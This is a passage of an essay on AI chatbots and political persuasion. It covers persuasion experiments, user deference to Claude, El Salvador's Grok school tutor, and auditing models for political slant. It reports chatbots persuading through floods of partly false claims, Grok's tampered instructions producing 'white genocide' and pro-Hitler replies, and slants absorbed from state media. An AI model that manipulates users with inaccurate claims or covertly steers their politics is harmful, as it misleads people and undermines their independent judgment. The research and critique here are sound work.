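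Greater persuasiveness tended to come with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers. But when a 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other strategies. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points, and 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate. False claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims quickly, because telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

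*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a related experiment on voters, published in *Nature*. More than 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. People presumably hold firmer opinions about well-known candidates than about particular policies, but even their opinions of the candidates moved a little.

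### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared such chatbots with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. They randomly assigned each participant to a typed conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or a chatbot that discussed a non-political subject, and did not say whether the partner was human. In the first three experiments, the persuasive conversations were about one of ten British policy positions and typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI systems came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and the best human persuaders in most groups could win £1,000.

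The table gives the shift each human group produced and how much larger the shift was with AI. Shifts are measured in points on a 100-point scale, compared with the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
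| Elite competitive debaters | Chose the issues; about 8 hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a tool built on the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. A conversation with an AI system contained about 37 factual claims, or more than two a minute. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

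A user could check each of those claims, but not at that rate. The total number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no connection with how often its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People may also take many arguments as a sign of a strong case. If the last explanation is right, participants were responding to the quantity of reasons without weighing them. A system that can produce a long list for either side gives them no guide to which side is right, so its influence is not merit-sensitive.

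Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person, so the results do not show how people respond when they know. Earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, which fits with the failure of warnings about writing assistants.

The effects faded considerably. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the shift from talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, researchers again questioned 2,782 participants from the second study, typically ten months after the conversation. The shift from talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift from talking to people had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. They gave about 21p more after talking to AI, and about 7p more after talking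 to professional canvassers, than after the non-political chat. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The Chinese politics books had a more durable effect, but pupils had studied them for an exam, whereas these participants talked with a stranger for a few minutes.

### Deferring to the chatbot

All these experiments measured verdicts, such as whether a participant supported a policy. A person can change her mind on ten policies and still judge the eleventh for herself. But if she gets used to asking a chatbot what to think, its slant can affect her answer to every question she brings to it. That habit is a disposition, and there is a different kind of evidence about it.

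Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values. In their example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might mislead her about what lives there, press her into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that does not express her view.

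Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, so the study offers little direct evidence about political judgment. Still, some users showed striking deference, calling the chatbot "Master" or "guru" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. Others sent, word for word, romantic messages it had written for them, then returned for the next one.

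Users seem to have liked many of these conversations, since those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. Some users later regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Among conversations with user feedback, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why, but the mix of people who gave feedback may have changed. They could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not see whether users formed habits over time.

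Sharma and colleagues object to deference only where it leads to false beliefs, borrowed judgments or actions a person would disown, and they point out that children rightly defer to their parents. This is a sensible way to measure harm, but it overlooks someone who asks a chatbot about every public question and gets good answers. Her opinion of the courts would be accurate only as long as the chatbot's answers were, and if the answers got worse she might have no way to tell.

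*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* gives some reason to think that people defer to AI selectively. In one experiment, participants at first preferred advice from AI in 27 per cent of moral dilemmas, and in 47 per cent once the quality of that advice was evident. When the researchers did not disclose the source, the share rose to 53.7 per cent. So people became more willing to rely on AI when they saw that it gave good advice, though some distrust remained. These figures measure preference, and people may not act on the advice they prefer.

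*The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, a 2026 review of research on computer-generated advice, describes resistance to AI advice as "neither universal nor stable". People sometimes ignore a program that outperforms them and sometimes rely heavily on its advice, especially on subjects they know little about. Most citizens know little about most public questions, so they may rely heavily on AI advice about politics. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that studies of how moral advisers influence people remain scarce, although some have found that AI advisers subtly change people's moral judgments.

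An experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closer to testing a habit, because participants used the same AI system for 300 rounds. In each round, they judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw the answer of the system, which had a built-in bias, and could then change their own. They switched in about a third of the cases where the system disagreed with them and almost never where it agreed. Their own judgments also became more biased. Judging faces is very different from judging a constitution, but the participants had little at stake and no obvious reason to trust the system beyond being told that its makers had trained it for the task.

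### Years of use

In most of these experiments, paid adults had a short conversation or wrote a short text with an AI system that favoured one side. Some differences between these experiments and years of daily use could make the effect smaller. Outside a study, few people would sit through fourteen minutes of argument about a policy, just as most of the students in Beijing ignored foreign news when they could read it for free. Friends, teachers and newspapers would also give users other arguments. Writing aids are harder to avoid, since they can influence people who only wanted help with an essay.

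Repetition might make the effect larger. Suppose each monthly conversation moves someone ten points, and 40 per cent of any shift survives from one month to the next. Her total shift just after each conversation would approach 10 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. It would be smaller if she grew bored with the arguments or learned to discount them. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects, and the answer probably matters more than the size of any single shift.

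Researchers can measure a shift in political opinions because their participants already had opinions, which a six-year-old learning to read with an AI system mostly lacks. The standard in *Who's in Charge?* has the same limitation, because it is based on whether a person's judgments fit her own values. If she formed those values while talking to a chatbot every day, her judgments could fit them perfectly because both came from the chatbot.

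These experiments also do not capture what happens when most of a population uses the same aid. Jakesch and colleagues point out that other people read what users write, so a slant can spread to readers who have never used the program. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help may give readers a wrong impression of a writer and her opinions. If this happened on a large scale, citizens could misjudge what their neighbours think, and the fear of isolation that Noelle-Neumann described could then silence people who are in the majority.

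It would also be hard to find a comparison group. The study of the Chinese books depended on provinces switching in different years, but a company can update its chatbot for everyone on the same day, and updates can make a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points in how far they shifted people's opinions and by 12.5 percentage points in the share of their claims that were accurate. A school system that introduced an AI tutor in some regions a few years before others would allow a better comparison, if it kept the tutor the same in the meantime and pupils in the other regions were not already using something similar at home.

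## An AI tutor for a whole country's schools, and which replies still hold

The government of El Salvador is putting an AI tutor into its public schools in stages. On 11 December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2025) announced that it would deploy its chatbot Grok in more than 5,000 of these schools over the next two years, for over a million pupils. According to NDTV, more than 1.2 million children attend Salvadoran public schools, so the plan would reach most of them.

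### Grok in Salvadoran classrooms

xAI promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and adapts to each pupil's pace, and said it would develop the system together with the government. It did not say who would decide how Grok answers a pupil who asks about the president, the courts or the civil war. The announcement does not mention civics or history at all, and neither xAI nor the government appears to have published any rules on political content since.

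So far there is no evidence that the tutor, Grok, gives patriotic civic education. Pupils use it for mathematics, science and reading, according to Exame's *Bukele troca Bitcoin por IA e cria política extrema* (2026), a Brazilian magazine article that draws on reporting by The Economist. The World Bank (2026) has approved a loan of $501 million for a related programme to improve reading and mathematics in grades 2 to 11. But reading texts could carry civic content, and Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026) reports that the same government has revived "civic Mondays" in schools, introduced new rules on courtesy and banned inclusive language. An update could also add civics to the tutor at any time.

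In June 2026, 1,198 pupils at 171 schools piloting the AI tutor scored close to the 2022 German and Swedish averages on an international test of reading, mathematics and science. President Nayib Bukele said that the programme had since spread to more than 1,000 schools and would reach every public school within 18 months, according to Infobae's *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (2026). The World Bank warned that the results did not represent the whole school system. The government had chosen the schools partly for their internet connections and for teachers who were ready and willing, according to El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026), and Exame reports that the pupils were volunteers.

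Nobody can tell how much of the result is due to Grok. Bukele says AI tutors were only part of the reform, which also trained teachers and supplied new materials. Two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, make some of the software, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación* dates the first pilot, in ten schools, to 2024, a year or more before the agreement with xAI. At the end of November 2026, Infobae's *La ruta de Bukele para consolidar a El Salvador como potencia regional* (2026) still described Grok's introduction as gradual.

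Exame reports more about who runs the programme than about what it teaches. The presidential palace directs it, and education ministry officials have little access to the pilot schools. Many teachers have lost their jobs. xAI has not disclosed the price. The agreement includes periodic audits and rules for governing the system, according to Infobae's report on the free tutor. No audit results seem to be public.

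### Estonian chatbots and talking founders

Other governments are making similar deals. Singer (2026), a New York Times journalist, reports that Microsoft has agreed to provide AI software and lessons in using it to over 200,000 teachers and learners in the United Arab Emirates, and that Kazakhstan will get a version of ChatGPT for 165,000 educators.

Estonia's programme, AI Leap, contrasts with El Salvador's. President Alar Karis announced it in February 2025, and it began that September with about 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades and their teachers. A foundation backed by the state and private companies runs it. OpenAI supplies ChatGPT, and teachers have also trained on Google's Gemini. The organisers want pupils to learn about the biases and risks of these tools as well as their uses, and asked for a version of ChatGPT that responds to schoolwork with guiding questions rather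 than finished answers.

AI Leap is not a civics programme either. But Estonian pupils join it at about sixteen, after nine years with human teachers, whereas the Salvadoran plan includes primary schools. Estonian pupils also have many other sources of information. Reporters Without Borders ranked Estonia second in the world for press freedom in 2025 and El Salvador 135th.

An American project from the same year did use AI for patriotic teaching. PragerU, a conservative media organisation that is not a university, worked with the White House and the Department of Education on an exhibition for the country's 250th birthday. In its AI-generated videos, signers of the Declaration of Independence tell their stories. The John Adams in the videos says that "facts do not care about our feelings", a slogan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. The real Adams said that facts are stubborn things,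 while defending British soldiers in court in 1770.

The videos are close to the heroic history Galston proposed, except that their heroes lend prestige to a current political movement as well as to institutions. Yet every viewer sees the same video, so a historian can point to the slogan and a teacher can compare it with Adams's own words. Grok may well be less slanted than PragerU's Adams, but its slant would be harder to find in a million separate conversations.

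### From second grade to the ballot

Suppose a Salvadoran girl, Ana, gets a Grok tutor in second grade. It helps her learn to read, corrects her essays and explains the news. At eighteen she votes for the first time. As an adult, she can get medical advice through DoctorSV, a government app that uses Google's Gemini to sort patients' symptoms, and answers to initial legal queries from a tool at the public attorney's office. Both services already exist, though different systems run them. If a single system did all this, and most Salvadorans used it every day, it would be a pervasive AI system, meaning one that much of a population uses from childhood on to learn, write and judge.

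The system could then shape much of Ana's adult opinion of the state, but whether the state produced that opinion depends on who controls the answers. If the president's office writes the tutor's instructions, the manufactured-consent objection applies just as Brighouse stated it. If xAI writes them and goes easy on the government to keep its contract, the government gets the same support without asking for it. Or xAI might favour only itself. When Ana votes for or against a party that wants to regulate AI companies, she will have learned what regulation is from one of those companies' products. Her acceptance of the company's power would be as doubtful as a schoolchild's acceptance of the republic after years of reciting the Pledge.

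Nobody has measured this kind of influence over years of childhood. The experiments on writing aids and chatbots lasted minutes, and the effects mostly faded where researchers followed up. We can still compare the replies to the charge by assuming that a pervasive AI system has some lasting effect, since the charge would need no reply if it had none.

### A slant that a few people can change

Every language model learns from text that somebody chose to publish, so it will have some slant. Hannah Waight and her colleagues traced part of that slant to governments. They found that models gave answers more favourable to governments when asked in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Since such countries differ in many other ways, the researchers then studied China in detail. The data that developers use to train models included articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated.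 When the researchers gave an openly available model extra training on such articles, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Commercial models were also more positive about them in Chinese than in English.

A government can therefore influence a chatbot without contacting the company that makes it, and without anyone at the company intending the result. This is the best support so far for the inevitability reply. El Salvador's government has less scope for such influence, because Salvadorans write only a small part of the world's Spanish. But few foreigners write about a Salvadoran town's budget or a minor court ruling, so much of a model's training data on such subjects may come from the government's own publications.

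Findings like these also weaken the excuse. Once developers know that state media make their models favor a government, they resemble James, the expert manager who happily left an inherited cafeteria arrangement in place. Doing nothing is then a choice about what Ana reads, because they could instead leave out some of the articles, add independent reporting, or correct the answers in later training.

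Much of a chatbot's slant is also far easier to change than its training data. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the hidden instructions that the model receives with every conversation. In July, after further changes, Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network X, and the company apologised. Musk has also said publicly that he would have answers he disliked corrected. In an afternoon, a few engineers could change the politics of a tutor used by a million pupils, whereas Chinese officials needed six years to introduce their new politics textbooks and had to print them where anyone could read them.

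Because an AI tutor's slant can be changed quickly, it can also be corrected quickly. An error in a textbook may last until the next edition, whereas xAI fixed its chatbot within days. After the May incident, the company began to publish Grok's instructions. In July, readers could see a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and could see that xAI then deleted it. So although some slant is unavoidable, that does not excuse any particular one, and the people who control the instructions have less excuse than a textbook author who must wait ten years for a revision.

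### How many systems a country needs

Levine's competition reply was that schools have rivals for pupils' attention. A pervasive AI system can absorb those rivals, because people may come to hear them through it. Ana might ask it what the bishop's sermon meant, or have it summarise a newspaper she doesn't have time to read. She would still hear from the bishop and the newspaper, but in versions the system wrote.

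Condorcet's jury theorem shows why this matters for consent. Suppose that 105 citizens judge whether a court reform is fair, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all adopt the answer of one AI system that is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority will also be right only 60 per cent of the time, and their unanimous vote will be no better evidence than a single ballot.

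If the citizens are divided evenly among five systems, each right 60 per cent of the time independently of the others, and everyone follows their own system, the majority will be right about 68 per cent of the time. That is an improvement, but it recovers less than half of the accuracy lost when the 105 citizens stopped thinking for themselves.

Real systems also seem less independent than the example assumes. *IssueBench* found that they share slants, perhaps because they learn from much of the same text. Governments can also pressure all the suppliers at once. Chinese rules require the makers of generative AI to uphold core socialist values. In July 2025 President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only models that meet his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A supplier that wants to sell to the government has a reason to build its ordinary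 product to the same standards.

El Salvador already has several suppliers, but each does a different job. A pupil who asks Grok whether the courts are fair will not get a second answer from the software that drills her in fractions. The competition reply holds only if pupils put the same question to more than one system, and the makers of those systems are accountable to different people.

AI could make the second requirement much easier to meet. Ana could compare two chatbots in less time than it takes to find a second newspaper, and an Estonian teacher trained to use both ChatGPT and Gemini could make the comparison a classroom exercise. One system can also present the views of many parties, but then a single company shapes how every view is presented, and Ana can't tell from the conversation whether the opposition's views are presented well.

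### Whose justice vouches for a company

According to the justice reply, how citizens came to accept a state matters little if the state is just. Applying this reply to El Salvador therefore requires judging whether its state is just, and the evidence is mixed. Exame reports that homicides fell from 38 per 100,000 people in 2019 to 1.3 in 2025 and that about nine in ten Salvadorans approve of Bukele. Over the same years his government suspended constitutional guarantees, jailed nearly 2 per cent of the population, often on little more than suspicion, filled the constitutional court with allies and abolished presidential term limits. BTI (2026), a report that assesses democracy and government in each country, describes widespread human rights violations and restricted public access to information. In November 2026 parliament extended the emergency powers for the 57th time, with one vote against,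 according to Diario Digital Cronio's *El Salvador impulsa proyectos de inteligencia artificial en educación y salud*.

Much of the president's support is presumably merit-sensitive, because people can see for themselves that their streets are safer. Fewer can see what happens in the prisons. A tutor that mentioned the murder rate whenever it was relevant, but the arrests only when a pupil asked, would improve many children's opinion of the state without telling them anything false.

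A company raises a further difficulty because it has no courts or elections to offer as proof of its justice. In *Power and AI*, the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what power is for, how it is exercised, and who holds it. Even if Grok's answers about El Salvador were accurate and fair to everyone, and so served a good purpose, Salvadorans could still object that one man in another country can change them overnight and that they cannot remove him. Like the residents of the annexed country, they could admire the results and still complain that nobody had asked for their consent.

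A defender could reply that private companies have always written textbooks, and nobody demands that a publisher be legitimate. But the state takes responsibility for textbooks, and its officials can read a book before approving it or choose another. No official can read a million pupils' conversations in advance, and in El Salvador education officials hardly get into the pilot schools. Exame reports that parliament approved loans of $576 million for the education programme and the second phase of DoctorSV with no real debate. The government has vouched for xAI without showing the public that it checked.

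Regulation could supply some of the missing checks, but the same government would have to write the rules. Global Voices' *AI hype narrative reaches the public healthcare system in El Salvador* (2026) reports that a Salvadoran official has promoted a technology conference in the country for people who do not want to be "left behind in regulatory stagnation". If the state vouches for the company, and the company's product helps form the citizens who will later judge the state, then neither has been judged independently.

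Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offers a better version of the justice argument in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Rawls applied his principles of justice to the basic structure of society, meaning the main institutions that shape people's rights and prospects. Gabriel argues that AI systems are becoming part of that structure, so the principles apply to them as well. A tutor that affects which children learn to read well is a plausible case. On this view, a company's system has to meet the standards itself, including the publicity condition, and the company can't rely on the state it works for to justify the system. Salvadoran parents who do not know the price, the content rules or the audit results cannot tell whether the system meets those standards.

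### Rules against verdicts

Some developers have tried to keep their models out of politics. OpenAI's published Model Spec tells its models not to steer users towards an agenda and, by default, to describe the significant views on a disputed question fairly. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to give balanced information on contested questions and to use neutral terms. It compares them to professionals who deal with the public and generally keep their opinions on divisive issues to themselves. Neither document applies to Grok.

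Both companies in effect give the disposition reply, since their models may help people reason but should leave political conclusions to them. They are stricter than MacMullen, who would let a school teach children that juries are fairer than judges. If Ana used such a system, it would probably describe both kinds of trial and their strengths, and let her decide.

The rules still require somebody to decide which questions are open. Whether El Salvador should keep its emergency powers is contested. Whether the police may hold a man for years on an anonymous tip is also contested there, but most human rights lawyers would consider it settled. If the system treats the second question as settled, it gives Ana a verdict against her government. If it sets out two sides, it implies that reasonable people differ on the question, which is also a verdict, and one that suits her government. In its 2025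 Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and supporting evidence. Where nine in ten people approve of the president, acceptance and evidence may call for very different answers.

The two companies also let businesses that build products on their models change some of the political defaults, within limits. A debating club can reasonably ask for a one-sided opponent, but an education ministry that orders a tutor is the same kind of customer, and it could ask for one that is warmer about the nation. OpenAI forbids such customers from systematically distorting facts or stopping users from exploring other viewpoints. That would rule out Galston's history, but perhaps not a curriculum that has little room for the prisons.

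Anthropic's constitution also raises a difficulty that Edenberg found in Rawls. It asks Claude to avoid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately, and to judge legitimacy by whether people gained the power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. These tests are sensible, and a government that packs its constitutional court would do badly on them, but they are a liberal democrat's tests. If most of a population learned to think about politics with such a system, it would also learn a liberal democratic view of what makes a state legitimate, and a monarchist could object that people had been taught the answer before they debated the question.

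Balanced answers may themselves form habits in students. A boy whose father is in prison without trial might ask his tutor about the emergency powers and get three calm points for them and three against. After years of such answers, he might become a fairer-minded citizen, or he might lose his capacity for the outrage that Pitkin described. A rule against giving verdicts does not help a developer choose between these dispositions.

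If Merry is right that few teachers start the political discussions Gutmann's ideal requires, there is a good case for an AI tutor. A tutor that gave every child the strongest opposing argument whenever an essay made a political claim could provide far more practice than one weekly lesson. A school system could study whether pupils would get into the habit of hearing the other side or only of asking the tutor, but no such study of children seems to exist yet.

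### Order, and a tutor that a country cannot do without

Someone following Galston might argue that a common AI system would make a country more stable. If each party's supporters read only their own side's news, they may not agree on who won an election. A system that gave everyone the same accurate account of the vote count would help losers accept the result, and it could do this without teaching anyone to love the constitution. This is the most attractive way to apply the stability reply to AI, because it would support the limited kind of order that free judgment needs.

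It does not extend to loyalty, and El Salvador shows why. Bukele's government has answered Williams's first question, how to secure order, with unusual success. In a university poll that Exame cites, 2 per cent of Salvadorans named crime as their main worry in May 2026, while more than 70 per cent named the economy. Such a government can hardly claim that its schools must teach loyalty to prevent disorder. The emergency powers, in force since March 2022, have outlasted most of the violence that prompted them, which suggests that a stopgap can last a long time when the people who benefit from it decide whether it is still necessary.

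An AI tutor could be even harder to withdraw. Schools that have dismissed teachers can't easily go back to teaching without the software, and a generation that learned to write with a tutor may not want to write without one. A company that supplies such a service can bargain with the government over its contract and regulation. The country would then be stable only as long as the company stayed reliable and its owner friendly.

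A single system can also be a source of disorder. When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, most of the people who saw it were adults using a social network, and many were amused or appalled. In a school system, a similar fault could reach classrooms across the country on the same morning. Education Week (2026) reports a review by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates media for families, which found that Grok does not effectively identify children or teenagers and can give them unsafe answers. The review covers the public chatbot. The version in Salvadoran schools may have better safeguards, but xAI has not described them in detail.

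### Asking the tutor for the case against it

A chatbot seems well suited to the critical scrutiny that Brighouse requires of civic education. Ana could ask it in the evening for the best argument that the president should have left office after one term, explained in words that suit her age, then raise an objection and get a reply. She would not have to face a teacher's disapproval or speak in front of classmates whose parents adore the president. Easton warned that English pupils may be afraid to question democracy in class, and a chatbot would let them do so in private.

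That depends on the conversation being private. Exame reports fears that the Salvadoran programme will concentrate children's data with the government and the technology companies. If Ana suspects that someone in the presidential palace can read her questions, she will probably ask only about safe subjects such as fractions.

Some evidence suggests that how much a chatbot persuades people can depend on whether it is right. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. A chatbot then answered that evidence. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In the few cases where the conspiracy had really happened, the conversations did not reduce belief. This is striking because the researchers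 had told the chatbot to argue against every theory. However, the model had no stake in the answer, and the facts on these questions were fairly clear.

The objection that criticism means little when the shaper supplies it also applies to Brighouse's proposal, since he would have state schools teach pupils to criticise the values of the state. His version is safer than an AI tutor mainly because thousands of different people would carry it out. One teacher might choose weak opponents for the values she likes, but other teachers will choose differently, and a pupil meets dozens of teachers over twelve years. A single model that picks weak opponents does so for every pupil in the country, and Ana would have no other teacher to make different choices.

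On the other hand, an auditor can examine a model in a way that nobody can examine a teacher. Philosophers judging whether the Pledge is merit-sensitive could only imagine the institutions getting worse, but an auditor can run that test on a chatbot. She could tell the tutor about a president who replaces the judges of the highest court and then stands for another term, setting the story first in El Salvador, then in Nicaragua, then in an invented country. She could make the story worse step by step, with more arrests and less evidence. If the tutor stays favorable about the Salvadoran case but turns critical of the others, its influence is not merit-sensitive, and she can prove this with the transcripts.

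Developers have already done something similar. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gave models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as essays for and against the same policy, and scored whether they handled both equally well. Grok 4, then the current version, scored 96 per cent, slightly more than Anthropic's models. Anthropic released the method so others could check and repeat it. But an AI model did the scoring, and the questions concerned American politics. Nobody seems to have published such a test in Spanish on Salvadoran politics, or on the version of Grok that Salvadoran schools use, though it would cost very little compared with a loan of $501 million.

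If independent auditors tested the tutor every month and published the results, Salvadoran parents could know more about it than most American parents know about their children's civics teachers. Parents would need these tests to learn what the model does, because the company's published rules would only describe what its developers want. Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who live under a power should be able to work out for themselves whether its holders exercise it legitimately. Salvadorans would need auditors whom neither xAI nor the president could dismiss, and newspapers free to report the results, which El Salvador, ranked 135th for press freedom, may not have.

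Knowing that the tutor is slanted would not be enough to protect pupils, since warnings did not protect the adults who wrote with biased assistants. Counterarguments on request would also do little for children who never ask for them, if they behave like the students in Beijing who ignored foreign news until somebody gave them a quiz. Teachers would probably have to assign the work. A class might read an investigation by El Faro, a Salvadoran newspaper that moved its legal base to Costa Rica in 2023 after years of conflict with the government, then ask Grok to summarise the same events. The pupils could list what the summary left out, which would let them check the tutor against criticism it did not write. This needs no new technology, but schools would have to keep their teachers and the government would have to allow the assignment.
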